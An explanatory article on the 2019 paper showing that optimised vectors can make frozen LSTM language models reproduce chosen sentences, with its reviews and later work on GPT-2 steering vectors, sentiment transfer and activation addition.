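# Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences? The 2019 paper by Subramani, Bowman and Cho

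## The question and the method of turning a sentence into a vector

An unconditional language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It gets no separate input, such as a question or a sentence in another language, to determine what it writes. In *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019) asked whether such a model can still produce any sentence chosen in advance. They kept the trained model's weights fixed and searched for a sentence vector, z, which is a single list of numbers that makes the model write the chosen sentence when added to its internal state. The search nearly always succeeded for the largest of their three models.

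### Why the decoder was the open question

Many language systems combine an encoder, which turns text into numbers, with a decoder, which turns numbers into text. In a translation system of the 2010s, for example, the decoder might have produced an English sentence from the encoder's output for a Kurdish one.

By 2019 researchers had encoders they could reuse across tasks. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, introduced ELMo, a language model trained on about 30 million sentences. For each new task they froze its weights and fed its internal states for the text to a smaller network built for that task. On six tasks, including question answering and sentiment analysis, this cut the error of strong baseline systems by 6 to 20 per cent. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, then set new records on eleven tasks with one pretrained encoder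 and one extra output layer per task. BERT fits the idea of a fixed, reusable encoder less well, because its main method updates all the weights for every task.

There was no equivalent for decoders. Subramani and Suresh (2020), in *Discovering Useful Sentence Representations from Large Pretrained Language Models*, observed that most decoders were still specific to one task and trained from scratch. They gave the example of translation from Kurdish to English, where there is too little parallel text to train a whole system. With a general-purpose decoder, a single frozen model that can write the output for many tasks, a developer might need to train only a Kurdish encoder, which is much smaller. In the meta-review explaining why it accepted the 2019 paper, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019) also called the use of pretrained decoders an important open question on which no proposal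 had been particularly successful.

*Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026), a later retrospective, breaks the idea into three requirements. It must be possible to feed a vector into the frozen model, that vector must make the model write the desired output, and an encoder must be able to compute the vector from the task's input. In 2019 nobody had shown that a general-purpose decoder was possible, though Subramani notes that people now take such decoders for granted because anyone can prompt one large model to translate or summarise.

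The 2019 paper examines only whether suitable vectors exist, not whether an encoder can compute them. That is the right question to settle first, because if no vector makes the model produce a given sentence, no encoder can supply one. Even if such a vector exists, computing it from a Kurdish sentence may be too hard for an encoder, a problem that later researchers took up.

### The state inside the model

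A language model assigns a probability to a whole sentence by going through it from left to right. For a sentence of T tokens, x_1 to x_T, the probability is a product:

p(x_1, …, x_T) = p(x_1) × p(x_2 | x_1) × … × p(x_T | x_1, …, x_{T−1})

Each factor is the probability of one token given the tokens before it. To generate text, the model computes this probability for every possible next token. A decoding procedure then picks one and adds it to the text, which the model uses to make the next prediction.

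The three models in the 2019 paper were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the usual design for language models before the transformer displaced it. An LSTM is a recurrent network: it takes in one token at a time and carries a state forward from each step to the next. In every layer the state has two parts. The cell state c works as a running memory, and the hidden state h is what the layer passes upwards. In the standard design the update at step t is

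c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

where ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. The forget gate f_t holds values between 0 and 1 that fix how much of the old memory survives. The input gate i_t does the same for the new content g_t, and the output gate o_t governs how much of the memory shows in the hidden state. The network computes the gates and the new content from the current token and the previous hidden state. From the top layer's hidden state it then computes a probability for each of the 20,234 tokens in its vocabulary.

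The paper needs a measure of how large this state is. With l layers and d numbers in each hidden state, and as many again in each cell state, the model dimension is

d* = 2dl

The largest model had two layers and d = 1,024, so d* = 2 × 1,024 × 2 = 4,096. The other two had d = 512 and d = 256, so their d* values were 2,048 and 1,024.

Subramani, Bowman and Cho represented each sentence with a vector of fixed size instead of the full record of these states, because the size of that record depends on the length of the sentence. The model passes through T + 1 states for a sentence of T tokens, counting the starting one. In the largest model, a ten-token sentence therefore produces 11 × 4,096 = 45,056 numbers, and a thirty-token sentence produces 126,976. An encoder with a fixed-size output could not produce both records, and there is no simple way to compare them.

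### Adding the vector

Write s_t for the whole state after step t, hidden and cell parts of all layers together, and f_θ for the frozen network with weights θ. Ordinarily s_t = f_θ(s_{t−1}, x_t). With the sentence vector it becomes

s_t = f_θ(s_{t−1} + z, x_t)

At every step, the method adds the same z to the LSTM's previous state before the network processes the next token. The part added to the cell state changes the memory directly, from c_{t−1} to c_{t−1} + z_c. The part added to the hidden state changes the gates and the new content, because the network computes those from h_{t−1}.

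Adding the same vector to the network's state at every step can produce a different word each time, because the state changes with every token and the network responds non-linearly to the sum. The search looks for a vector that leads the network to generate the chosen sentence.

Subramani, Bowman and Cho add the vector to the cell state at every step because information is lost over time. If the forget gate were 0.9, for example, a vector added only at the start would shrink to about 12 per cent of its size after twenty steps. Adding it at every step keeps it at full strength through the last word.

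Subramani, Bowman and Cho also wanted to vary the size of z, called d′, to find out how small it can be. If d′ is smaller than the state's size, d*, z can't be added to the state directly. A fixed, untrained random matrix W_z therefore maps z to d* dimensions, and the network receives s_{t−1} + W_z z. This restricts the search, because with d′ = 1,024 in the largest model, z can shift the state only within a random 1,024-dimensional subspace of its 4,096 dimensions. When d′ = d*, z needs no expansion, and Subramani's retrospective writes this case as plain addition.

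When z is larger than the state, the method cuts it into K slices, each the size of the state. In the largest model, a z of 8,192 numbers gives two slices and a z of 16,384 gives four. At each step, soft attention uses the current state to compute K weights that sum to one, and the model receives the weighted average of the slices. The weights can change from step to step, so a larger z can influence the start of the sentence differently from the end. This too adds no trained parameters, and everything specific to the sentence stays in z.

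### Fitting the vector to a sentence

To find the vector for a given sentence, the authors maximise the log-probability that the frozen model assigns to it:

ẑ = argmax over z of Σ_t log p(x_t | x_<t, z)

Here x_<t stands for all tokens before position t. The sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product above and is easier to optimise. Ordinary language model training uses the same formula but adjusts the weights and sums over millions of sentences. This search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts only the numbers in z to fit one sentence, so each new sentence needs its own search.

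The search starts from some initial z and computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change of z raises the log-probability fastest. Subramani, Bowman and Cho used nonlinear conjugate gradient, a method that combines the current gradient with the previous search direction, for at most 10,000 iterations per sentence. They turned to it after Adam, the common choice for training neural networks, failed at this task. Conjugate gradient was slow, and Subramani recalls that graphics processors could not easily speed it up at the time, which held back adoption.

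The objective is non-convex, so the search may climb to a local peak and miss a higher one elsewhere. Success in writing the sentence from z shows that a suitable vector exists, but if the model fails, the experiment cannot show whether there is no such vector or the optimiser did not find it.

The method therefore has no encoder in the usual sense. One referee remarks in the paper's NeurIPS reviews that the optimisation process takes its place. This process needs the finished sentence to start, so it is useless for translation, where that sentence is not yet available. Li and Liang (2021) contrasted their own method with this one in *Prefix-Tuning*. They also froze the language model and optimised continuous vectors, but they fitted one set of vectors per task, such as describing a table in words, and used it for every input of that task. They noted that fitting a vector for each sentence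 limits the application to reconstructing sentences.

### From the vector back to text

To test a fitted vector z, the authors gave the model only z and a start-of-sentence marker and had it generate a sentence. They used beam search with a width of five to approximate the most probable sentence under the model. Beam search keeps the five most probable beginnings, extends each by every possible next token, keeps the best five results and repeats. Checking every sequence by brute force is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 20,234 tokens allows about 10^43 sequences of ten tokens.

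In the procedure that Subramani describes, the beam search is not given the length of the original sentence. It stops when the model produces an end-of-sentence token or when the output reaches 100 tokens, so the vector must make the model end the sentence in the right place as well as produce the right words. One of the NeurIPS referees had suspected that the search was given the original length, which would have inflated the scores.

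During fitting, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens. When it generates a sentence from the fitted z, it predicts each token from the ones it has already generated. If the fifth token is wrong, the model has to predict the sixth from a prefix that z was not fitted to handle. It may still get the rest of the sentence right, or it may write something else.

Text generation researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. It also affects translation systems trained in the standard way, though how much it matters in practice is debated. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports experiments on three datasets in which exposure bias was partly responsible for "hallucinations", or output unrelated to the source text, when systems translated text unlike their training data.

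The mismatch does no harm to sentence recovery if z gives the whole sentence a probability above one half. Every beginning of that sentence then also has a probability above one half, which makes it more probable than any other sequence of the same length, so a beam search that ranks candidates by total probability will return the sentence without error. Ten tokens at 99 per cent each meet this condition, with a product of about 0.90. At 90 per cent each, the product is only about 0.35, though the search may still succeed. At a constant probability per token, the product shrinks as the sentence grows, so a longer sentence needs a higher probability for each token to meet the condition.

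### Scoring the result

Recoverability measures how much of the original sentence comes back. The paper uses three scores. Exact match, as Subramani and Suresh define it, is the share of tokens that are correct, so a score of 99 per cent does not mean that 99 sentences in 100 came back whole. Prefix match is the length of the correct run from the start of the sentence to the first error, as a share of the original's length. It suits a model that writes from left to right, where an early error can spoil what follows. BLEU, a standard machine translation score, runs from 0 to 100 and measures the overlap in sequences of one to four words, with a penalty for output that is too short.

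The original sentence in this example is "the ministers met in Geneva on Tuesday to discuss trade", and each of its ten words counts as one token. The table shows hand-calculated scores for three possible outputs, using plain BLEU and exact match, which compares tokens position by position.

| Output | Exact match | Prefix match | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| the ministers met in Geneva on Monday to discuss trade | 9/10 | 6/10 | 66 |
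| the ministers met in Geneva Tuesday to discuss trade | 5/10 | 5/10 | 67 |
| the ministers said they would not discuss the plan further | 2/10 | 2/10 | 0 |

The first output has one wrong word, which barely lowers exact match. The second is missing the word "on", which moves every later word one place forward, so exact match counts them all as errors. BLEU scores these two outputs almost the same because it counts matching word sequences wherever they occur. The third output diverges from the original sentence after two words. The word "discuss" reappears, but in the wrong place, and no three-word sequence matches.

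From these scores the authors derive the effective dimension of a model's sentence space. It is the smallest size of z at which average recoverability over a set of sentences passes a chosen threshold τ:

d̂′(θ, τ) = min { d′ : average recoverability with z of size d′ > τ }

If a model scored an average BLEU of 70 with vectors of 1,024 numbers, 92 with 2,048 and 99 with 4,096, its effective dimension would be 2,048 at τ = 90 and 4,096 at τ = 95. The result depends on the threshold and on which sizes the experimenters tried. The optimiser may also miss a vector that exists, which lowers the average and can make the effective dimension too high, so the result is best read as an upper estimate of how many numbers the model needs.

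## What the 2019 experiments found

### The models and the sentences

In their NeurIPS paper, Subramani, Bowman and Cho tried to recover 100 sentences with each of their three LSTM language models: small (256 units per layer), medium (512) and large (1,024). They trained the models on articles published before November 2010 in English Gigaword, a large archive of news-agency text. They trained one version of each model on 50 million sentences and a weaker version on 10 million, both with a single pass through the data. They put all the text in lower case, so recovering a sentence means recovering its lower-case form.

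Subramani, Bowman and Cho used perplexity to measure how well each model predicted news text. A model with a perplexity of 50 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among 50 equally likely tokens, so lower values are better. On articles from November 2010, the large model scored 65.9 after training on 10 million sentences and 47.4 after training on 50 million. The small model improved from 122.9 to 77.2.

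Subramani, Bowman and Cho drew the 100 sentences at random from the same November 2010 articles, which none of the models had trained on. They tried nine sizes of sentence vector, doubling from 128 numbers to 32,768, and started the search for each sentence from ten random points. When the vector was smaller than the model's state, they also drew ten random matrices to expand it. This design requires at least 9,000 searches per model.

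The repeated searches guard against lucky starting points, and their scores varied little. Many different vectors recovered the same sentence about equally well, so an encoder would need to find only one of them.

### How recovery grows with the size of the vector

An appendix to the NeurIPS paper gives the average scores. For the large model trained on 50 million sentences, they include the following:

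| Numbers in z | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| 128 | 12.5 |
| 512 | 51.5 |
| 2,048 | 75.0 |
| 4,096 | 99.0 |
| 8,192 | 94.5 |

Recovery improves as z gets larger, until z has 4,096 numbers, the model dimension d*. With 128 numbers, z can shift the state only within a random subspace that has about 3 per cent of the state's dimensions. With 4,096, z can shift every part of the state independently, and the model can reproduce nearly every sentence.

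The score dropped from 99.0 to 94.5 when z grew from 4,096 to 8,192 numbers, probably because the optimiser had more trouble finding good vectors in the larger space. Above d*, the model receives a weighted average of slices of z. If two slices are identical, their average is the same slice whatever the weights, so every vector that works with 4,096 numbers has an equivalent with 8,192, and no sentence should become harder to produce in principle.

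The three models trained on 50 million sentences compare as follows:

| Model | Perplexity | Model dimension d* | Size of z where recovery peaks or levels off | Exact match there (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 77.2 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 73.0 |
| Medium | 62.1 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 87.0 |
| Large | 47.4 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 99.0 |

The medium model also levels off at its own d*, but 13 per cent short of full recovery. Larger vectors brought no real improvement, so the shortfall must come from the network or the search, not from z having too few dimensions.

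With 2,048 numbers in z, the medium model scores 87.0 and the large one only 75.0, although the large one is a much better language model. The large model scores lower because 2,048 numbers cover only half the dimensions of its state, whereas they cover the medium model's whole state. Covering the state thus seems to matter more than the number of values in z. NeurIPS Reviewer 1 saw a trend for larger models to need smaller vectors, but the published scores only partly support this. The small model never passes 80 per cent, the medium model needs at most 2,048 numbers to do so, and the large model needs 4,096.

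The small model is an exception to the pattern. It recovers the most sentences with eight slices of 1,024 numbers each, eight times its d*. A likely reason is that one constant shift gives too little control over such a small state, while eight slices let the shift change during the sentence. Reviewer 1 similarly suspected that having several vectors to attend to gave the model more to work with, and suggested using slices for small vectors too. That would have separated the effect of size from the effect of the mechanism, because the published method switches from a random matrix to attention exactly at d*. However, the extra freedom did not help the medium model, so this explanation is incomplete. The authors suggest that the best size of z may depend strongly on sentence length.

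Subramani, Bowman and Cho give 8,192 dimensions in their conclusion, which does not match these results. Their table peaks at 4,096 for the large model, and they also give 4,096 when they discuss the results, so 4,096 is the figure to rely on.

### What the exact-match score counts

A second inconsistency is that the scores in the appendix table don't fit the token-level formulas in the NeurIPS paper. Under those formulas, every token that counts towards prefix match also counts towards exact match, so exact match can never be lower than prefix match, but it is lower in every row of the table.

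Subramani, Bowman and Cho most likely actually counted the share of sentences that were recovered whole. A sentence with one wrong word near the end would then add nothing to exact match but most of its length to prefix match, which gives the order in the table. Every exact-match score in the table is also a multiple of 0.5, which is natural for a count of successes but would be a strange coincidence for an average over thousands of tokens.

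Judging from the numbers, the score appears to count whole sentences. This reading makes the main result stronger than the token-level formula would, because it means the large model reproduced 99 per cent of sentences without any error. It also agrees with the paper's statement that nearly every sentence has a single vector that recovers it perfectly.

The scores in the table move in steps of 0.5, which corresponds to 200 searches per score. The paper describes ten searches for each of 100 sentences, or 1,000 in total, which would give steps of 0.1. The table may therefore rest on fewer searches than described, though this would hardly change the overall pattern.

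### Sentence length and training

The averages don't show how strongly recovery depends on sentence length. For most combinations of model and vector size, recovery falls steadily as sentences get longer and approaches zero beyond about 30 tokens. The exception is the large model with a vector of at least 4,096 numbers, which still scores 80 per cent or more on long sentences.

Subramani, Bowman and Cho attribute the decline to the vector's fixed size, which may not leave room for everything in a long, complex sentence. They point to early neural translation systems, which also got worse as sentences grew longer. Another cause is that once the model had generated one wrong token, it rarely got any later token right.

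These two explanations apply to different stages of a failure. Beam search always finds a sentence if the fitted vector gives it a probability above one half, so every failed sentence must have had a probability of one half or less. The first error therefore comes from an imperfect fit, and the spread of errors explains how much of the sentence goes wrong after that.

Recovery depends on the language model's quality as well as its size. Subramani, Bowman and Cho report that, for a given size of z, recovery improves as the model is trained. Comparing the three model sizes could not separate the effects of size and quality, since the larger models were also better predictors. The effect of training suggests that the vector does not carry the whole sentence alone. If a model already assigns high probability to a weekday after "the prime minister said on", it can produce the right one with less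 information from z.

### Beam width and the choice of optimiser

NeurIPS Reviewer 3 worried that wider beams might lower the scores, as they often do in text generation, because a wider search sometimes finds a sequence that the model assigns a higher probability but that is worse than the narrow search's result. Subramani, Bowman and Cho tried other beam widths and kept a width of five because the results hardly changed. One would expect this from well-fitted vectors, since a narrow beam is enough to find a sentence when the model gives each of its words a much higher probability than the alternatives.

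The choice of optimiser made a much larger difference. When Subramani, Bowman and Cho replaced conjugate gradient with Adam at a learning rate of 0.0001, recovery never rose above 1 BLEU on a scale of 100, meaning the output had almost nothing in common with the original sentences. They had trained the language models with Adam at the same learning rate, so the failure was specific to the search for z.

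This is weak evidence against Adam itself. Adam typically changes each number by at most about the learning rate in one step. At a learning rate of 0.0001, it would need about 10,000 steps to change a number by 1, so a search with too few steps could end far from any good vector even if it moved in the right direction. Adam later succeeded on the same kind of problem with GPT-2.

Subramani, Bowman and Cho found that the outcome of the search was quite sensitive to the optimiser and the initialisation, and concluded from this difficulty that a simple encoder was unlikely to work without further effort. Results varied little across the ten random starts, which is consistent with this sensitivity if the general scale of the starting values matters more than the particular draw.

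### Testing the word "arbitrary"

The 100 test sentences came from Gigaword, the same news archive as the training data, and were written only shortly after that data. News agencies reuse set phrases, and many of the people and events in the November 2010 articles would have been in the earlier ones. Reviewer 1 called it "disingenuous" to speak of arbitrary sentences on this basis, as the paper's title does. The reviewer also noted that Gigaword is much narrower than the text used to train BERT, and that much of the interest in pretrained models lies in applying them to new kinds of text.

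Subramani, Bowman and Cho responded with two further tests. In one, they took 50 random sentences from a translation dataset of TED talks and processed them with the same vocabulary as the news text. Recovery was again nearly perfect. Talks contain first-person stories, jokes and direct address, which are rare in agency reports, so the result shows that the method does not depend on news style.

The test is still modest. TED talks are fluent, mostly standard English, and a sample of 50 sentences can reveal only common failures. Even if all 50 had been recovered exactly, the true failure rate could still have been about 6 per cent. The authors did not choose sentences that might be especially hard, such as ones full of rare names, figures or deliberate grammatical errors.

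In the other test, they used 50 sequences of random tokens instead of sentences. The model recovered short sequences, but recovery dropped quickly beyond about 25 tokens. They inferred that z does more than memorise the text. If z only stored tokens for the model to read off in order, thirty random tokens should be no harder to recover than thirty tokens of news. Since they are harder, the frozen model's knowledge of English must help it recover the news text.

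That inference is sound, and it agrees with the finding that better-trained models recover more. But it reveals little about how much information the vector and the model each supply, which researchers later measured. It also doesn't show that z represents the meaning of a sentence, because a vector could just correct the model's wrong predictions and leave the rest to the model.

The vector could often make the model produce random sequences of up to a couple of dozen tokens, even though the model would otherwise assign them extremely low probability. Reviewer 1 found the comparison between sentences and random sequences intriguing and took it to show that the model can memorise "arbitrary *sentences* and not arbitrary strings", but this contrast applies mainly to longer texts.

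### Objections that remained

Reviewer 1 raised the score to 6 because of the new results but was still unsure how to put the findings in context. Reviewer 3 called the added results encouraging and still recommended acceptance. But some of the original objections remained.

One limitation was that the study treated English as a proxy for all languages, and the TED sentences were also in English. Languages with richer word forms, such as Finnish or Turkish, might behave differently because a single word can break into many tokens, so a sentence with the same content could have more tokens.

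Reviewer 1 also questioned how useful the method would be to people who build text generation systems. By then, most such systems used attention, which lets the decoder use every part of the input as it generates text. A decoder that depends on one vector lacks this access. The decline in recovery on long sentences strengthens the objection, since researchers added attention to early translation systems largely to avoid compressing a long sentence into a single vector.

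Reviewer 2 asked how the method would apply to a language model that uses attention, such as GPT. An LSTM has a single running state, which is an obvious place to add the vector. GPT is a transformer, in which each step uses the stored results of all earlier steps in many layers, so there are many possible places to add a vector. Subramani, Bowman and Cho describe their framework as independent of the model's architecture, but they tested it only on LSTMs.

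Another objection, which Reviewer 1 considered the major caveat of the work, was that the authors had not studied the geometry of the vector space, for instance whether similar sentences have vectors close together. The authors mention that one could examine this by moving gradually from one sentence's vector to another's and reading what the model writes along the way, but they did not try it. The geometry matters because an encoder will never produce a target vector exactly, and its task is much harder if a slightly different vector produces nonsense instead of a similar sentence.

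Reviewer 3 thought it reasonable to be optimistic that an encoder could imitate the search, and was more hopeful than Subramani, Bowman and Cho. The experiments provide no direct evidence either way, since every vector came from an optimiser that already had the target sentence. NeurIPS (2019) acknowledged in its meta-review that the paper did not deliver a usable pretrained decoder. The conference accepted the paper because it answered whether one can steer a pretrained language model into generating a given sequence at all, which anyone working on the problem would naturally ask.

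## From sentence recovery to steering vectors in GPT-2

### Moving the test to a transformer

A NeurIPS referee had asked how the method would apply to a model like GPT. Subramani and Suresh addressed the question in 2020 using GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI had released the year before. A transformer first represents each token as an embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers in the version they used. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network processes each position separately. After the last layer, the output head turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

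Subramani and Suresh compared several places to add the vector z in this design, using 64 sentences from film dialogue, classic books, news and Wikipedia, with four random starts for each sentence. The exact match score was 4.1 per cent with z added only at the output head, 44.8 per cent with z only at the embedding, 98.8 per cent with z at the embedding and in every layer, and 99.0 per cent when z was also added at the output head.

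They blame the poor result at the head on the limited capacity of that final step, and a line of arithmetic shows why it is limited. If W is the head's weight matrix and h_t the last hidden state at step t, the scores are

W(h_t + z) = W h_t + W z

The term W z is the same at every step, so each word in the vocabulary gets one fixed bonus or penalty for the whole sentence. A vector that favours "ministers" as the second word favours it equally as the third or fourth word. When z enters at a lower layer, the remaining layers combine it with the text so far, so the same z can favour different words at different steps.

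In the main test, with sentences of up to 100 words, a z of 768 numbers gave an average BLEU of 98.4. Scores for the four genres differed by less than one point, which is better evidence that the method can recover arbitrary sentences than the 2019 paper's results on news text and 50 TED sentences. BLEU fell to 86.7 with 384 numbers and to 35.3 with 192.

Recovering sentences from the largest LSTM required 4,096 numbers, enough to shift every part of its state independently. GPT-2 required only 768, the width of one layer, even though it has twelve layers and the method added the same 768 numbers to all of them. Sentence recovery therefore does not always require enough numbers to shift every part of a model's state independently.

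Subramani and Suresh also split the vector's 768 numbers into slices, as the 2019 method had done with its largest vectors, and used soft attention to mix the slices at each step. Exact match fell from 99.0 per cent to 82.8 with two slices and to 49.4 with four. In GPT-2, being able to vary the vector during the sentence did not make up for having fewer numbers in each slice.

They found these vectors with Adam, the optimiser that had failed on the LSTMs, and concluded that simple optimisation was enough. Their experiment doesn't show why Adam worked this time, because they had changed the architecture, the places where z enters and the learning rate, which they raised from 0.0001 to 0.01. At the higher rate, Adam can move about 100 times as far in one step. Nobody reran the LSTM search at that rate to see whether it would have succeeded.

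Li and Liang had a similar difficulty when they optimised vectors for whole tasks. In their preliminary experiments, direct optimisation was very sensitive to the learning rate and the starting values, so they used a large feed-forward network to generate the vectors from a smaller matrix, and trained both. This sensitivity makes the learning rate a plausible cause of the 2019 failure, though it doesn't rule out the others.

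### Where and when to add the vector

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, gave the optimised vector the name "steering vector". They used the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 and narrowed down where the vector has to go. Their test set had 256 sentences from the same four genres. They again used Adam, with at most 500 steps per sentence, and measured recovery in BLEU:

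| Place of the vector | Added at every time step | Added at the first time step only |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 34.0 | not reported |
| Layer 6, after self-attention | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Layer 7, after the feed-forward network | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| All layers | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Output head | 6.7 | not reported |

Adding the steering vector at one middle layer is enough to recover a sentence, and almost any other layer works nearly as well, except at the two ends of the stack. When the vector is added after the last layer's feed-forward network, recovery falls to 6.3, about the same as at the output head, because almost no computation remains after that point.

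Adding the vector only once, at the start of the sentence, also works. The 2019 method kept adding z because an LSTM's memory can fade from step to step. GPT-2 stores its results for the start token, and self-attention can use them directly at every later step.

A vector that enters only at the start resembles a prompt, the text a user puts before the model's output. Subramani and colleagues therefore also tried placing optimised vectors in front of the sentence, as if they were the embeddings of extra tokens. On the book sentences, one such vector gave 81.7 BLEU, five gave 94.3 and ten gave 98.7. Fifty vectors, or 38,400 numbers, did no better than ten. They describe recovery with this approach as much lower, which is true for one vector but not for ten, which came within 1.3 points of a perfect score.

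### Storing the text or using the model

A steering vector is large enough to store a sentence outright. Its 768 numbers take up 1,536 bytes at two bytes each. Subramani and colleagues estimate that a sentence of 128 words takes 896 bytes as plain text, or 7 bytes per word. At that rate, a 20-word sentence takes 140 bytes, about one-eleventh the size of its vector. Perfect recovery alone is therefore weak evidence that the vector relies on what GPT-2 learned in training.

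Both GPT-2 papers tested this with random tokens, as the 2019 paper had done. Subramani and Suresh found about five times as much error on random sequences as on real sentences, but the error was still small. Real sentences scored 98.4, so random sequences must have scored roughly 92. The 2019 paper's LSTM had recovered only short random sequences, so GPT-2 is much easier to steer into producing random text.

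Subramani and colleagues added a third kind of text, real sentences with their tokens shuffled. Recovery was best for the original sentences, worse for the shuffled ones and worst for random tokens. They inferred that steering vectors encode some information about word order. But GPT-2 predicts normal word order better than shuffled order, so the vector has less to correct, which would explain the results equally well. Under both explanations, GPT-2's knowledge of language helps recovery, but these scores suggest that the vector could achieve most of the recovery without that help.

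### The space around a sentence

The GPT-2 papers also examined the geometry of the vector space, which the 2019 paper had left unexplored.

For each of 64 book sentences, Subramani and colleagues searched for a vector that reproduced it, starting from eight random points. All eight searches succeeded for 63 of the sentences. They then plotted the vectors of 20 sentences in two dimensions using t-SNE, and each sentence's vectors formed a tight, separate cluster, though t-SNE can make clusters look more distinct than they are. The average of a sentence's eight vectors also reproduced it, with a BLEU of 99.4. This is better evidence than the plot, because if the solutions lay in scattered, unconnected regions, their average would usually fall outside all of them.

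Moving in a straight line from one sentence's vector to another's shows how far such a region extends. In an example from Subramani and Suresh, the line runs from "Mine is a long and a sad tale!" to a sentence about an old civil war cemetery. The first sentence comes out unchanged for the first fifth of the way. A slightly inaccurate vector can still give the right sentence, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to train an encoder. Further along the line, "tale" becomes "story", and at the midpoint GPT-2 writes "It's a long-running civil war." Other lines are less smooth, and one passes through a point where the model writes the letter B over and over.

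Distances between steering vectors also carry some information about meaning. Subramani and colleagues used STS-B, a set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and compared the ratings with the similarity of the two sentences' steering vectors. The rank correlation was 52, where 100 is perfect agreement. Averaging each sentence's hidden states gave 47 with BERT and 26 with GPT-2. SBERT, an encoder trained on pairs of sentences with known logical relations, reached 77. Steering vectors are also impractical for this task because each one takes a separate search.

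Random sampling worked worst. The team took 4,000 steering vectors of restaurant reviews, measured the mean and variance of each of their 768 dimensions, and drew 24 new vectors from normal distributions with those values. Only five produced full sentences, and the rest gave single words or fragments such as "kitchen" and "item link". Sampling each dimension independently ignores any relation between them, which may be why it failed. The regions that produce sentences may also fill only a small part of the space.

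### Changing sentiment by arithmetic

The 2019 experiments could only reproduce the input sentence. Subramani and colleagues wrote that their later work on steering vectors went far beyond this, because they could use the vectors to produce new sentences. They tested this on Yelp reviews, turning positive sentences into negative ones and vice versa.

To make a negative sentence positive, they first found steering vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative sentences. They averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other:

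z_offset = mean(z_positive) − mean(z_negative)

They then found the vector for the sentence they wanted to change and added the offset, scaled by a number λ:

z_new = z_sentence + λ · z_offset

GPT-2 writes the new sentence from z_new. The only labels are the sentiments of the 200 example sentences.

With "the desserts were very bland." as the input, nothing changes at λ = 0.5 or λ = 1. At λ = 1.5 the model produces the intended edit, "the desserts were very tasty." Steering from positive to negative works less well. The input "it is always good to find quality local spots when traveling." loses only the word "quality" at λ = 1.5, and at λ = 2 it becomes "it was always going to be a long time.", which drops the local spots along with the praise. In other cases, large values of λ made the model repeat words.

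The sudden switch is consistent with each sentence having a region around its vector in which every point gives the same text. A small offset stays inside that region and changes nothing. Even λ = 1, the full distance between the average positive and average negative vectors, was often too little. By the time the vector leaves the region, it may have moved far enough to lose the content too.

Subramani and colleagues scored the results with a sentiment classifier and measured how much of the original wording remained. On these two measures together, the method was about as good as several autoencoders, which are models trained to compress sentences into vectors and restore them. Systems based on machine translation techniques did much better, though the team noted that those used a different test set and trained directly on the task's data. With ten examples per class instead of 100, the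 method was still competitive with the autoencoders.

The same procedure scored well on some of 19 other style changes, such as emphasising an adjective, but part of the score may come from copying the input. The scores count single words shared with a reference answer, and when the task calls for a small edit, an unchanged sentence already shares most of its words with that answer. The team used λ = 0.25 for these tasks, and in the published Yelp examples, even λ = 0.5 left seven of ten sentences unchanged.

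### Vectors without a target sentence

Sentiment transfer was expensive for what it did. It took 200 searches to build the offset and another for every sentence to be changed. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, got rid of the search. They run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally, at a chosen layer l. The steering vector is the difference:

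v = h_l("Love") − h_l("Hate")

While the model processes a new prompt, they add c · v at the same layer, where c sets the strength and is typically between 3 and 15. Without steering, the largest GPT-2 continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the "Love" vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

The method resembles the sentiment offset, since both subtract a vector for one kind of text from a vector for another. But Subramani and colleagues subtracted vectors that they had optimised to reproduce sentences, whereas Turner and colleagues subtract states that the model computes when it reads the prompts. This takes two runs of the model instead of thousands of optimisation steps. However, the user can no longer control the exact wording, because the vector makes a topic or mood more likely instead of encoding a target sentence.

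Turner and colleagues measured how a wedding vector affected continuations of "I went up to my friend and said". At the best layer, more than 90 per cent of 200 continuations contained a wedding-related word, against about 2 per cent without the vector. The vector barely changed the model's answers on a general-knowledge test of nearly 30,000 sentences.

They credit the 2022 paper, and work by Hernandez, Li and Andreas, with pioneering what they call activation engineering, which means controlling a model by changing its activations. They also cite the 2022 paper for the expectation that middle layers work best, although the effect in their own wedding test peaked at layer 6 of 48. Their main criticism is that the 2022 method needs a new search for every vector. They do not claim to have derived their own method from it, and mention that they had earlier developed activation addition on a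 network that moves an agent through a grid.

Prefix-tuning resembles the 2019 method, but the resemblance is not evidence that one led to the other. Li and Liang named prompting as their inspiration and cited the LSTM experiments as related work, though they used the word "steer" for the 2019 method a year before the term "steering vector" appeared. Prefix-tuning trained about 250,000 numbers to describe tables in words, and its results were comparable to those from retraining all of GPT-2's weights.

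### How optimised and difference-based vectors compare now

Researchers now use both kinds of steering vector, mostly to bring a concept into a model's answers. For example, a vector might make the model mention the Golden Gate Bridge while still doing what the user asked. An optimised vector for this purpose has to work for many prompts, so it is no longer fitted to one sentence.

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for this task, gives the clearest comparison. ReFT-r1, a method that trains its vectors, averaged 0.543 across two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, while vectors computed as the difference between average activations averaged 0.239. Training alone does not explain the gap, because the other trained steering methods in the comparison did worse than the difference vectors. On the larger model, prompting beat ReFT-r1 by a wide margin.

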